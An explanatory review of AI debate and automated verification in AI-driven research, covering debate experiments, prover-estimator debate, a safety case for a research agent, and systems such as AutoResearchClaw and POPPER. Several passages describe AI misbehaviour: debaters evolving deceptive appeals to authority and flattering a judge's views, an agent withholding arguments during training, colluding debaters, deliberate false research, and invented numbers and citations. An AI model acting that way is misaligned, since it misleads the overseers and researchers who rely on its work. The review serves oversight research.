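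Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In the usual design, one debater defends the correct answer and the other defends a wrong one. Both have read the passage, but the judge sees only their arguments.

Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate with this kind of debate than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had strong models debate before weaker judges. Debate helped the judges, and helped more when each debater wrote several arguments and used the most persuasive one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found similar results and also tried letting a debater choose which answer to defend.

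However, Buhl and colleagues observe that the improvement had not carried over to debates in which the judge knew as much or nearly as much as the debaters. They cite Kenton and colleagues' study and two earlier ones.

Much of the gain probably comes from hiding the passage from the judge. If the question is why a character left home, the debater with the right answer can quote the sentence that explains it, which gives the judge new information. If the judge has already read the passage, the debate can only help with its reasoning.

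Research systems differ in whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks. An agent that has run an experiment can quote a log that the judge hasn't seen, much as debaters in the QuALITY experiments can quote a passage hidden from the judge. In a Co-Scientist match, the Ranking agent simulates both sides and then judges them, so neither side has read anything that the judge hasn't. The QuALITY experiments provide little evidence about whether that kind of debate helps.

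Debaters can also mislead the judge more easily when the judge can't see the text, and so can't tell whether a quotation is real. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues had every quotation in their collaborative debates checked word for word. But an accurate quotation can still mislead if the debater leaves out the next sentence, and then the opponent has to notice the omission.

### Training debaters to win

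If persuasive debaters help judges, a developer might reward debaters for winning, whether or not they are right. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared this with rewarding them for leading the judge to the correct answer.

They changed the debaters' prompts instead of retraining the models. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One instruction was "You use statistics to win debates", and another was "You lie". Debaters using these prompts competed on QuALITY questions. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the worst half of each family and had a model write new prompts based on the rest. After 20 generations, they tested the best 15 prompts on new questions. Qwen 2.5 models did all the debating, judging and prompt-writing.

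In the persuasion version, a prompt rose in the rankings when it won a debate. Each prompt was used to argue for both the correct and the wrong answer, so defending wrong answers well also raised its ranking. In the truth version, two prompts formed a team, which rose when the judge chose the correct answer.

The table shows the judge's accuracy on the training questions minus its accuracy on the new ones, in percentage points. A large positive number suggests that the prompts had adapted to the training questions and worked less well elsewhere.

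| Training questions | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Persuasion had the lower figure in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Reedi and colleagues highlight the largest difference, 13.94 points, but it comes from the smallest model with only three training questions and three test questions. With 100 questions, persuasion was ahead by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 points for the largest, but behind by 1.6 points for the middle one.

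A small gap also doesn't mean the judge was accurate, since a prompt that left the judge guessing on both sets would have a gap of about zero. But Reedi and colleagues report that the persuasion prompts often matched or beat the truth prompts on new questions, so rewarding victory doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much here.

They also found a strong correlation (0.89) between how often a prompt won and how often the judge was right when both debaters used that prompt. This fits Irving and colleagues' hope that skill helps the honest side more. But the test used only ten questions, and one of the seven families of prompts was deliberately kept bad as a control. Including it would strengthen the correlation even if skill made little difference among the competent prompts.

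In one run, logical prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but prompts from the deception family overtook them in the last two. The evolved deceptive prompts instructed debaters to present themselves as leading authorities and to stress how many experts agreed with them. A judge that can't look up the experts has no good way to reject these claims. Reedi and colleagues advise against rewarding persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

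In research, a debater might say that most studies support its hypothesis. A judge that has only the transcript may believe this unless the opponent has read the same studies.

### Debaters who don't believe what they argue

QuALITY debates show whether a false answer is harder to defend than a true one, but not whether the debater defending the false answer believes it. Carro and colleagues tried to measure belief separately.

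The researchers took 300 questions about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a court judge should accept a bribe. They asked four models each question five times, then reworded it and asked again. They kept the 145 questions on which every model stuck to its own answer, and treated that answer as the model's belief. The models were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models. They debated one another on both sides of each question, with three turns each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

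All four were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues think this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is the judge's own prior beliefs. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, regardless of who defended it, and Carro and colleagues think these beliefs played a large part. Language models tend to have similar views on questions such as bribery, so a debater arguing for its own belief was probably often arguing for the judge's belief as well. Researchers could separate the effects of their beliefs by looking only at questions on which the debater and the judge disagree.

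These questions have no answer key, so the study can't show whether the judge was right. It does show several ways for a debater to gain an advantage that has nothing to do with the merits of its position:

- The stronger model tends to win. With each model arguing both sides, o3 had a win rate above 70%.
- When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings. The second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument and has the last word.
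- When the researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's beliefs, the model often chose to defend the judge's opinion instead of its own. Without that description, it rarely switched.

A developer can remove the advantage of speaking order by having both sides write at once, then showing the judge their arguments in both orders. The advantage of having a stronger model is harder to remove in a system that mixes models. If a strong model proposes a conclusion and a weak one attacks it, the conclusion may survive because of the mismatch. Swapping the models and running the debate again would show whether that happened.

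Carro and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5, compare individual arguments with their authorship hidden. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments a model made against its own belief as clearer and more relevant than those it made for that belief. A judge that scores clarity and relevance separately could therefore favour the side the debater doesn't believe, even though a judge reading the whole debate tends to favour the side the debater does believe.

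The main limit of these results for research is that a mistaken agent believes what it argues. Suppose an agent has confused two columns in a data file and argues that a treatment worked. Its opponent has to find the confused columns, without help from any difficulty the agent would have had in lying.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Sometimes the honest side knows that its opponent is wrong but can't say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described this problem after they tested debate with human debaters and judges. According to BlueDot's *Debate Update*, a narrated version of the post, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix for it.

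The wrong side can win because judged debate saves time by following only one line of an argument. If the dispute is about a large change to a program, for example, the critic has to know roughly where the bug is to steer the debate towards it.

Suppose a debater presents a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong and the conclusion depends on every step. If the critic knows which step is wrong, the judge checks that step and the critic wins. If the critic doesn't know, the judge might check ten steps at random. There is a 10% chance that these include the wrong one, so the wrong side wins nine times out of ten.

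Finding no error in the ten steps should hardly reassure the judge. If half of all such arguments contain one bad step, the chance that an argument is flawed after ten clean checks is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

or 47%, compared with 50% before any checks. More errors would be easier to detect. With five bad steps, ten random checks would find at least one about 42% of the time. The most dangerous argument is sound almost everywhere.

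The judge could check all 100 steps, but debate is meant for arguments too long to check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in a form a person could check. A 2024 protocol avoids obfuscation by making the debater write out the whole human-checkable argument, but this uses up most of the time debate was meant to save.

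An argument can hide an error even when the question is easy to answer. Suppose a debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. But the debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The critic has to choose a range where this is false, which would require finding a factor, and there is no known efficient way to do that. Both debaters can therefore know that the argument is wrong without being able to point to the error.

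A mathematician may likewise know a counterexample to a theorem without knowing which of the 100 lemmas in its proof fails. The counterexample settles the debate if the rules allow it. A data analysis can also involve a hundred decisions about which rows to exclude, how to merge tables, which units to use and which model to fit. A critic may be confident that the result is wrong because it contradicts well-established measurements, but fail to find the faulty merge.

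If the judge requires the critic to identify a specific error, it will accept flawed analyses whose errors are well hidden. But if it accepts "there must be an error somewhere", a critic can defeat a sound analysis with the same claim.

A data analysis is easier to check than the prime-number example because an agent can often rerun parts of the work, such as counting the rows before and after each merge. The problem is worst when every step looks reasonable and no quick test can show which one is wrong.

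### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the critic to win without finding the error. The critic estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be right, and the other debater has to show that these estimates are wrong.

The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
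2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She breaks the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
4. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
5. The system works out what these probabilities imply for the question and compares the result with Bob's earlier number. If the two differ in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
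6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 5 for it.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, human judgement settles the last subclaim, and the system compares Bob's number with that.

Suppose Alice correctly says that an analysis is sound, but Bob gives this a probability of only 30%. Alice says his number is too low and lists three subclaims that must all be true. If Bob gives each one an independent probability of 90%, they imply 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% for the whole analysis. That is 43 points above his first number, so Alice gains. Bob could stay consistent by giving each subclaim 67%, since 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 is about 30%. Alice would then pick a subclaim that the judge can check. The judge would find it true, and Bob would lose because his 67% was 33 points too low.

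Suppose Alice presents the flawed argument, which has 100 steps, as ten groups of ten, and neither debater knows which step is wrong. Bob gives the whole argument no chance of being sound and each group a 90% chance, because exactly one of the ten contains the error. Whichever group Alice picks, he gives each of its steps a 99% chance of being sound. These numbers are consistent, so comparing them between rounds doesn't help Alice.

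At the end, the judge checks one step. If Alice has said that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is sound and loses 0.99 when it isn't. On average, she gets

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

She gets no initial reward either, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right. In an ordinary debate, she would usually have won because of the hidden error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first protects Alice when she is right. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument meets a condition called stability, her average payoff is at least

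1/ρ^(d+1)

however much compute Bob uses. Here d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts.

The second guarantee limits what Alice can gain by being wrong. For any strategy she uses, some strategy for Bob keeps her average payoff to at most

P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η (eta) is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more compute. For example, if ρ is 4 and d is 2, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016. An Alice who is right only 60% of the time earns at most about 0.009 plus the margin. Training that raises her payoff should therefore push her towards correct answers.

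Bob needs more compute than Alice, but not vastly more if each round has few subclaims. The bound on his compute includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, so each additional subclaim multiplies that factor by eight.

These guarantees concern average payoffs over many questions, so a judge can still get an individual debate wrong. They show that a good strategy for Bob exists, but they don't show that training would find it. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate would be useful.

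### Arguments that survive small errors

Stability is the hardest condition to meet. An argument is stable with value ρ if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. If 400 of 600 studies support the drug, 100 of those 400 would have to reverse to produce a tie. Each supporting study must therefore have a 25% chance of being wrong before the majority can be certain to disappear, so ρ is 4.

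The argument with 100 necessary steps is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and every step is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

The protocol tends to reject an unstable argument even if it is correct. Bob can spread a little doubt over many steps, and Alice can't show that any one of his estimates is far off. Defeating obfuscated arguments means also rejecting some correct ones, because the protocol can't distinguish a sound but fragile argument from a flawed one. Alice only needs to find one stable argument for her answer, but some questions may not have one.

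Many scientific conclusions draw on several independent lines of evidence, so they may be stable enough for debate, but long proofs usually aren't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical claims and debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. A single research project may contain both stable and unstable claims. For example, whether most trials of a drug support it is a stable question, but the analysis of one trial can depend on every row of data having the right label.

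The proof of the protocol's guarantees is an example of how hard it can be to find an error in a long argument. The 2025 version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran no experiments, and the guarantees don't apply to the research systems described earlier, which don't train their debaters this way. A developer could still borrow some of the ideas. For instance, AutoResearchClaw's Skeptic could assign a 30% probability to unequal tuning explaining a result, without having to prove it. The system could then run its next check where the uncertainty is greatest.

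### A safety case that depends on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues outlined one for an AI system that does AI research, including research on AI safety. They wanted to show what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate.

In the sketch's scenario, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The agent has learned to answer honestly through prover-estimator debate, and this training continues while it is in use. The main danger in the scenario is that the agent deliberately produces false research.

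The case has four main claims. The last column shows the support that Buhl and colleagues could offer in 2025.

| Claim | What has to be true | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate as well as it can | The agent doesn't hold back winning strategies | No reliable way to check |
| Debating well means giving mostly correct answers | Obfuscated arguments don't win, arguments are stable, and judges are accurate | Theory for the first, none for the second, limited experiments for the third |
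| The agent stays honest during use | Continued training corrects new errors quickly | An argument, but no trial of the set-up |
| The remaining errors can't cause serious harm | Sabotage takes many wrong actions | A plan for analysing possible attacks |

Researchers have done the most work on the second claim. The proof for prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscated arguments only by assuming stability. Buhl and colleagues don't provide evidence for that assumption. Experiments with judges have mostly used reading-comprehension questions and short debates. The later tests by Reedi and Carro and their colleagues used model judges, so they don't show how often a human judge would be right about a research question.

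The first claim has a gap that better judges wouldn't close. An agent might avoid a strong argument during training so that training doesn't reinforce it. It would then seem to have learned to debate as well as it could, while withholding a useful criticism. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests, such as giving the critic extra training to see whether the other debater's rewards fall sharply, but none is yet a guarantee.

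Debaters could also collude by both leaving out an argument that would expose an error. Opposed rewards should discourage this, because either debater could win by using the missing argument. But in most research systems, the debaters are ready-made models, often copies of the same one, and neither is rewarded for exposing the other's errors.

Even a debate that explored every possible argument could reach the wrong conclusion. A debater might use the same phrase in two senses, with "works better" meaning more accurate in one subclaim and faster in another. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the switch. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this, though some other formats let a debater question its opponent about such inconsistencies. The right side can also lose because it can't break its reasons into steps. For example, an experienced researcher may correctly expect a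 project to fail without being able to prove it.

The fourth claim depends on how many errors it takes to do harm. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are wrong, it makes about ten errors. If the errors were independent, they would be very unlikely to produce sabotage that needs 50 wrong actions, but they could produce sabotage that needs only five. A more capable agent may need fewer wrong actions to do harm. It might also mislead readers with a paper that contains no false statements.

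Buhl and colleagues say nobody could yet make a strong case for safety this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases more generally for rarely treating a safety case as something developers should use throughout a system's life, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries.

In the sketch's final check, a version of the agent debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper passes because of a blind spot in the judge, repeating the debate adds little protection, because the judge will probably make the same mistake each time.

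## What can debate not check without outside evidence?

In one test, AutoResearchClaw wrote a complete paper about an experiment that couldn't answer its research question. The topic, labelled T10, was cross-validation on small datasets. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains a model on the rest, tests it on the held-back part, and repeats this with different parts. If the estimated accuracy is 84% but the model gets 80% right on new data, the estimate has a bias of four percentage points.

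The system set out to compare eight cross-validation strategies, and all eight showed exactly zero bias and no variation. Eight different methods are very unlikely to all be perfect on small samples, so the experiment was probably faulty. For example, the code might have compared each estimate with itself. But the zeros were real values from the experiment's log, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the paper passed the system's check for invented numbers.

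The zeros alone could have made a careful agent suspicious. But to find the fault, it would have needed outside evidence, meaning information the debaters did not produce, such as a code run, a retrieved paper or an expert's check.

### What the panels said about T10

Liu and colleagues compare this run, which had no human help, with one that received guidance at several stages. They describe the hypothesis panel in both runs but don't report the result panel's output in either.

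In the automatic run, the hypothesis panel accepted the plan without checking whether the strategies would give different results with the compute available. In the guided run, the Pragmatist warned that leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a new model for every data point, might take too long. The Contrarian questioned whether the experiment could detect meaningful differences. The synthesiser narrowed the hypotheses to address both objections. The guided run's experiment found differences among nine strategies, and the system's quality check gave its paper 8 out of 10, compared with 4 for the automatic run's paper.

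Liu and colleagues give the Contrarian some of the credit. But the human guidance also included an instruction to make sure the strategies gave different results, so this comparison can't show whether debate alone would have been enough. The automatic run also had a Contrarian, and its panel did not stop the plan.

An automatic checker flagged the problem, reporting that the conditions were identical and the variance was zero, but the run continued. A rule that stopped the run after such a warning would have helped more than another round of debate.

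### Checks that don't depend on argument

The check for invented numbers uses a registry of every value the experiment produces. The registry includes the result for each random seed and the mean and standard deviation for each condition. The writing agent can read the registry but can't change it.

AutoResearchClaw fills the paper's tables from the registry, then extracts every number from the finished text and looks for a match in the registry. It looks only within the relevant condition, so a score of 84% for one classifier can't support the same claim about another. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the system rejects the paper. It replaces unmatched numbers in other sections with a visible placeholder.

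In the ablation, three of the five papers accepted without the registry contained invented values. The mean quality score barely changed (5.48, compared with 5.62 for the full system), so the invented values could not be detected from it.

Both debate panels were still enabled in that test, but they finish before the system starts writing, so they could not see numbers invented in the draft. Reviewers at a later stage, who criticise the draft from at least three perspectives, could see them. But an invented number can look as plausible as a real one to a reviewer who doesn't compare it with the log.

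To check citations, the system looks up each reference by its identifier or title in up to four databases of academic papers. A language model then labels each reference as verified, suspicious or hallucinated, and the system deletes the hallucinated ones. This should catch papers that don't exist, but it doesn't show that a real paper supports the sentence citing it. Deleting a reference can also leave an unsupported claim in the text. In an audit of 20 papers, Liu and colleagues found a few places where the citation was gone but the sentence hadn't changed.

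A system can also run the code again. What it learns depends on what it changes.

| What changes | What the new run can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the code produces the reported number | A mistake that happens every time |
| The random seed | Whether the result was luck | Data leakage or a faulty measurement |
| One choice in the method | Whether that choice explains the result | Choices that nobody thought to change |

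In T10, running the same code again would probably have produced the same zeros. A better test would have added a strategy with a known bias, such as testing a model on its own training data, which usually makes the model look too accurate. If the code also reported zero bias for that strategy, the measurement would be broken.

Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Shah that supports this kind of test. When an agent's work had gone wrong, changing one step and rerunning it identified the responsible step far more reliably than a model judge, which read the record and did little better than chance.

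### Facts that the debaters don't have

Whether an idea is new depends on what other people have published, so agents can't settle it by reasoning alone. Gottweis and colleagues tested this with 200 ideas from biology papers published after their model's training cutoff. Co-Scientist's Reflection agent scored the ideas with and without web search. Because the ideas had already been published, the researchers treated them all as correct but not new. The table shows the average scores out of 10, with 95% confidence intervals.

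| Score | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 6.14 (5.93 to 6.34) | 2.38 (2.10 to 2.67) |
| Correctness | 7.40 (7.16 to 7.64) | 8.46 (8.20 to 8.73) |

Without search, the agent treated ideas from published papers as probably new. More agents running on the same model probably would not have helped, because none of them could have learned about these papers in training.

The rise in the correctness score is weaker evidence. The set contained no wrong ideas, so an agent that simply scored everything higher would have seemed to improve. The agent could also have found the original paper and accepted its claims without checking them.

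The difficult science questions in GPQA do have right and wrong answers, and search raised the agent's AUC on them from 0.643 to 0.651. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Search therefore helped the agent much more with finding out what was already known than with judging whether an answer was right.

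Gottweis and colleagues also used the recent papers to test whether the system could judge answers it couldn't look up. They filtered the search results to hide the published finding, which makes the task more like judging a new hypothesis. The agent's reviews then had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than chance. Giving the agent a summary of patterns from earlier reviews and tournament debates raised this to 0.597. The debates may have contributed to that gain, but the agent would still score a wrong idea above a right one about 40% of the time.

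Search also has gaps. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and has little access to negative results. If several laboratories had tried an idea, failed and published nothing, the idea could still look new and promising to every agent.

### Testing a hypothesis instead of debating it

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which agents test a hypothesis against data. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to prove their theories wrong. In one example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to communicate. The null hypothesis is that ZAP70 doesn't regulate it.

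The system works as follows:

1. A design agent proposes something that should hold if the null hypothesis is true. For example, the activity of ZAP70 and of genes linked to interleukin-2 should be unrelated across tissues.
2. A language model checks whether the proposed test is relevant, and rejects it if not.
3. An execution agent writes and runs code to test the prediction on real data. It reports a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the prediction is true.
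4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. If the product is large enough, the system rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a limit.

An **e-value** is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the return on a bet. Suppose someone stakes £1 against the null hypothesis, and each test multiplies the money by its e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, they end with at most £1 on average, whenever they choose to stop. The money can therefore reach £20 in at most one case in 20, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above £1.

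For example, suppose three tests give e-values of 2, 5 and 3. Their product is

2 × 5 × 3 = 30

To keep the chance of a false positive at or below 5%, the product has to reach 1/0.05 = 20. Since 30 is more than 20, the system rejects the null hypothesis.

POPPER calculates each e-value from the p-value:

e = κ × p^(κ−1)

Here κ (kappa) is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, so a test that finds nothing halves the evidence. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20, which is much stricter than the usual 0.05. In exchange, the system can decide after each result whether to run another test.

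These were the results for ZAP70:

| Test | p-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does its protein interact with others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Is its activity correlated with that of interleukin-2 genes? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity also affect the pathway? | No result | No figure |
| Do rare variants in the gene go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

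The last figure fits the formula if the test with no result also halved the evidence. Huang and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of a false positive, so the product had to reach only 10.

Keeping every test in the product accounts for repeated attempts, because the unsuccessful ones count against the hypothesis. Leaving out the first ZAP70 test would have doubled the final figure.

Running more tests helped POPPER detect more true hypotheses because each test could bring in new data. By contrast, most of VerifyAgent's runs remained unresolved after extra rounds of debate.

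### What the limit on false positives assumes

The mathematical guarantee depends on three conditions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test must also be true.
- Each p-value must be valid given the earlier results, and the agents must choose the test without seeing the data it will use. POPPER shows the design agent only descriptions of the data, such as table and column names.
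- The decision to stop can depend only on the results so far.

The condition about the main null hypothesis is the hardest to guarantee because it depends on what each test means. Two genes that are both active in immune cells can be correlated across tissues even if neither regulates the other. The correlation would be real, but POPPER would wrongly count it as evidence of regulation.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of each dataset so that any real relationship disappeared. They used DiscoveryBench, which covers six fields, including sociology and economics, and two sets of hypotheses about genes. The target false positive rate was 10%.

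| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| With Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Fisher's method is an older way to combine p-values. It assumes that the tests are independent, and it doesn't account for stopping when the results look good.

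Removing the relevance check roughly quadrupled the false positives on interleukin-2, even though the e-value formula stayed the same. Switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced the main results, to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had an even larger effect. With Haiku, the system accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. Newer models have replaced both, but the guarantee still depends on an agent choosing a relevant test and analysing it correctly.

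The shuffled data probably make POPPER look safer than it would be on real data. Shuffling removes misleading correlations, such as the one between two immune genes, along with the real ones. This experiment also can't test the proof's assumption that the agents' training was independent of the data. The gene databases are public, so a model might have learned which datasets show a link and choose those. What it learned would be useless on shuffled data.

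The relevance check also seems slightly lenient. It rated 85% of a sample of 90 proposed tests as following strongly from the hypothesis, compared with 77% for three of the study's authors. Huang and colleagues found that POPPER's failures most often came from a misread p-value (35.9%), followed by a weak test (28.1%) and a test that didn't follow from the hypothesis (17.2%), while only 0.8% involved hallucination.

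POPPER accepted between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses, so a hypothesis that doesn't reach the threshold may still be true. Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well on the interleukin-2 set but took almost ten times as long. Nine people are too few to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

### The verification gap

Ding and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the difference between what research agents can produce and what anyone can check. They examined 24 systems, mostly for computing research, and recorded what each system's developers had made public.

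| What the system's developers disclosed | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 of 24 |
| Random seeds or a record of the run | 9 of 24 |
| Any method for checking novelty | 9 of 24 |

Code may not be enough to reproduce a result without the random seeds or a record of the run. The survey also didn't test whether the published code still works.

Nine of the systems fed their results into the next step. In seven of them, that step depended on an internal score or a similar measure. For another, the public material didn't show how the feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that doesn't use language-model agents, used outside measurements to choose each new experiment.

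Some systems get an outside check at the end. A laboratory made ChatBattery's final candidate, and the laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's hypotheses also came after its tournament. These checks can show whether the chosen idea works, but they come too late to correct the earlier rounds. Robin did use laboratory results to propose more drugs, but the survey's sample didn't include it.

The survey's figures are approximate. One person did the main labelling, and a second labelled ten of the systems using only their papers' abstracts. The two agreed on 90% of the labels for released material but only 60% for novelty checks, so the figure for code is more reliable than the one for novelty.

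Ding and colleagues consider POPPER the clearest link so far between ideas that judges think are new and ideas that are valid. They note that POPPER needs a test that someone can run now, so it can't help with a new hypothesis that has no dataset or experiment yet.

Experimental results still need interpretation. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

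### When a person supplies the missing check

Liu and colleagues tested how much human help improved AutoResearchClaw's papers. They ran ten topics once in each of seven modes, scored the papers out of 10, and counted a score of 5 or more as an acceptance.

| When help was available | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 2 |
| At three fixed checkpoints | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
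| At selected points throughout | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 7 |
| At the boundaries between phases | 7 of 10 | 4.86 | 3 |
| At every step | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Only before the experiment | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Only after the experiment | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 3 |

Guidance at selected points worked best. Early guidance could make an experiment feasible. On one topic, it cut the design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. Later guidance could keep the paper from claiming more than the results supported, but it couldn't make up for missing results.

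The averages leave out failed runs. If each failure counted as the lowest score, 1, runs with help at selected points would average 6.02 and runs with approval at every step would average 5.19, which would cut the lead from 2.08 points to 0.83. But some of these failures were the right outcome. Of the 13 runs that produced no valid paper, 11 stopped because the system does not write a paper without usable measurements.

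The number of interventions is also unclear. Liu and colleagues report six for the selected-points mode and 23 for the every-step mode in one place, but 19 and 29 elsewhere. Extra pauses when the system was uncertain might explain part of the difference in the selected-points mode.

Approval at every step did much worse than approval at selected points, which is also odd. Each mode was supposed to receive the same guidance at the stages it covered, so the every-step mode should have received everything useful that the selected-points mode did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra approvals added noise. With only ten topics and one run of each, chance could also have contributed.

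The guidance came from a script, not from live researchers. For T10, the advice named the exact weakness that ruined the automatic run. The study therefore shows that the right advice can help, but not how often a researcher would think of it in time.

### Choosing a test and questioning its result

Debate can still help a system decide which evidence to collect. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a system can often check huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost. Biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative, so choosing a poor one wastes much more time and money.

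In the mouse example, one agent thinks drug X slowed the tumours, and another thinks the smaller starting tumours explain the difference. They could repeat the experiment with more mice but the same imbalance in starting size. If both agents see an 80% chance that the treated tumours will grow more slowly, that result would favour neither of them, because the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1.

Instead, they could match the mice by starting size and then randomly choose which ones get the drug. The agent who thinks the drug works might still put the chance of clearly slower growth at 80%, while the other puts it at 20%. Clearly slower growth would then favour the drug by 0.8/0.2, or four to one. Any other result would favour the starting-size explanation by the same ratio.

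Debate can't establish which result the agents will get. But if they have to state their predictions first, the system can use those predictions to identify the matched experiment as more useful than the repeat, and neither agent can easily change its explanation after the result.

Agents can also ask whether a finished experiment could have answered the question. For T10, the Skeptic could have asked what result would have shown that one strategy was better than another, and whether the code could have produced it. The panel could then have asked for a run with a strategy known to be biased. If that run also gave zero, the system should have gone back to the code instead of writing the paper.
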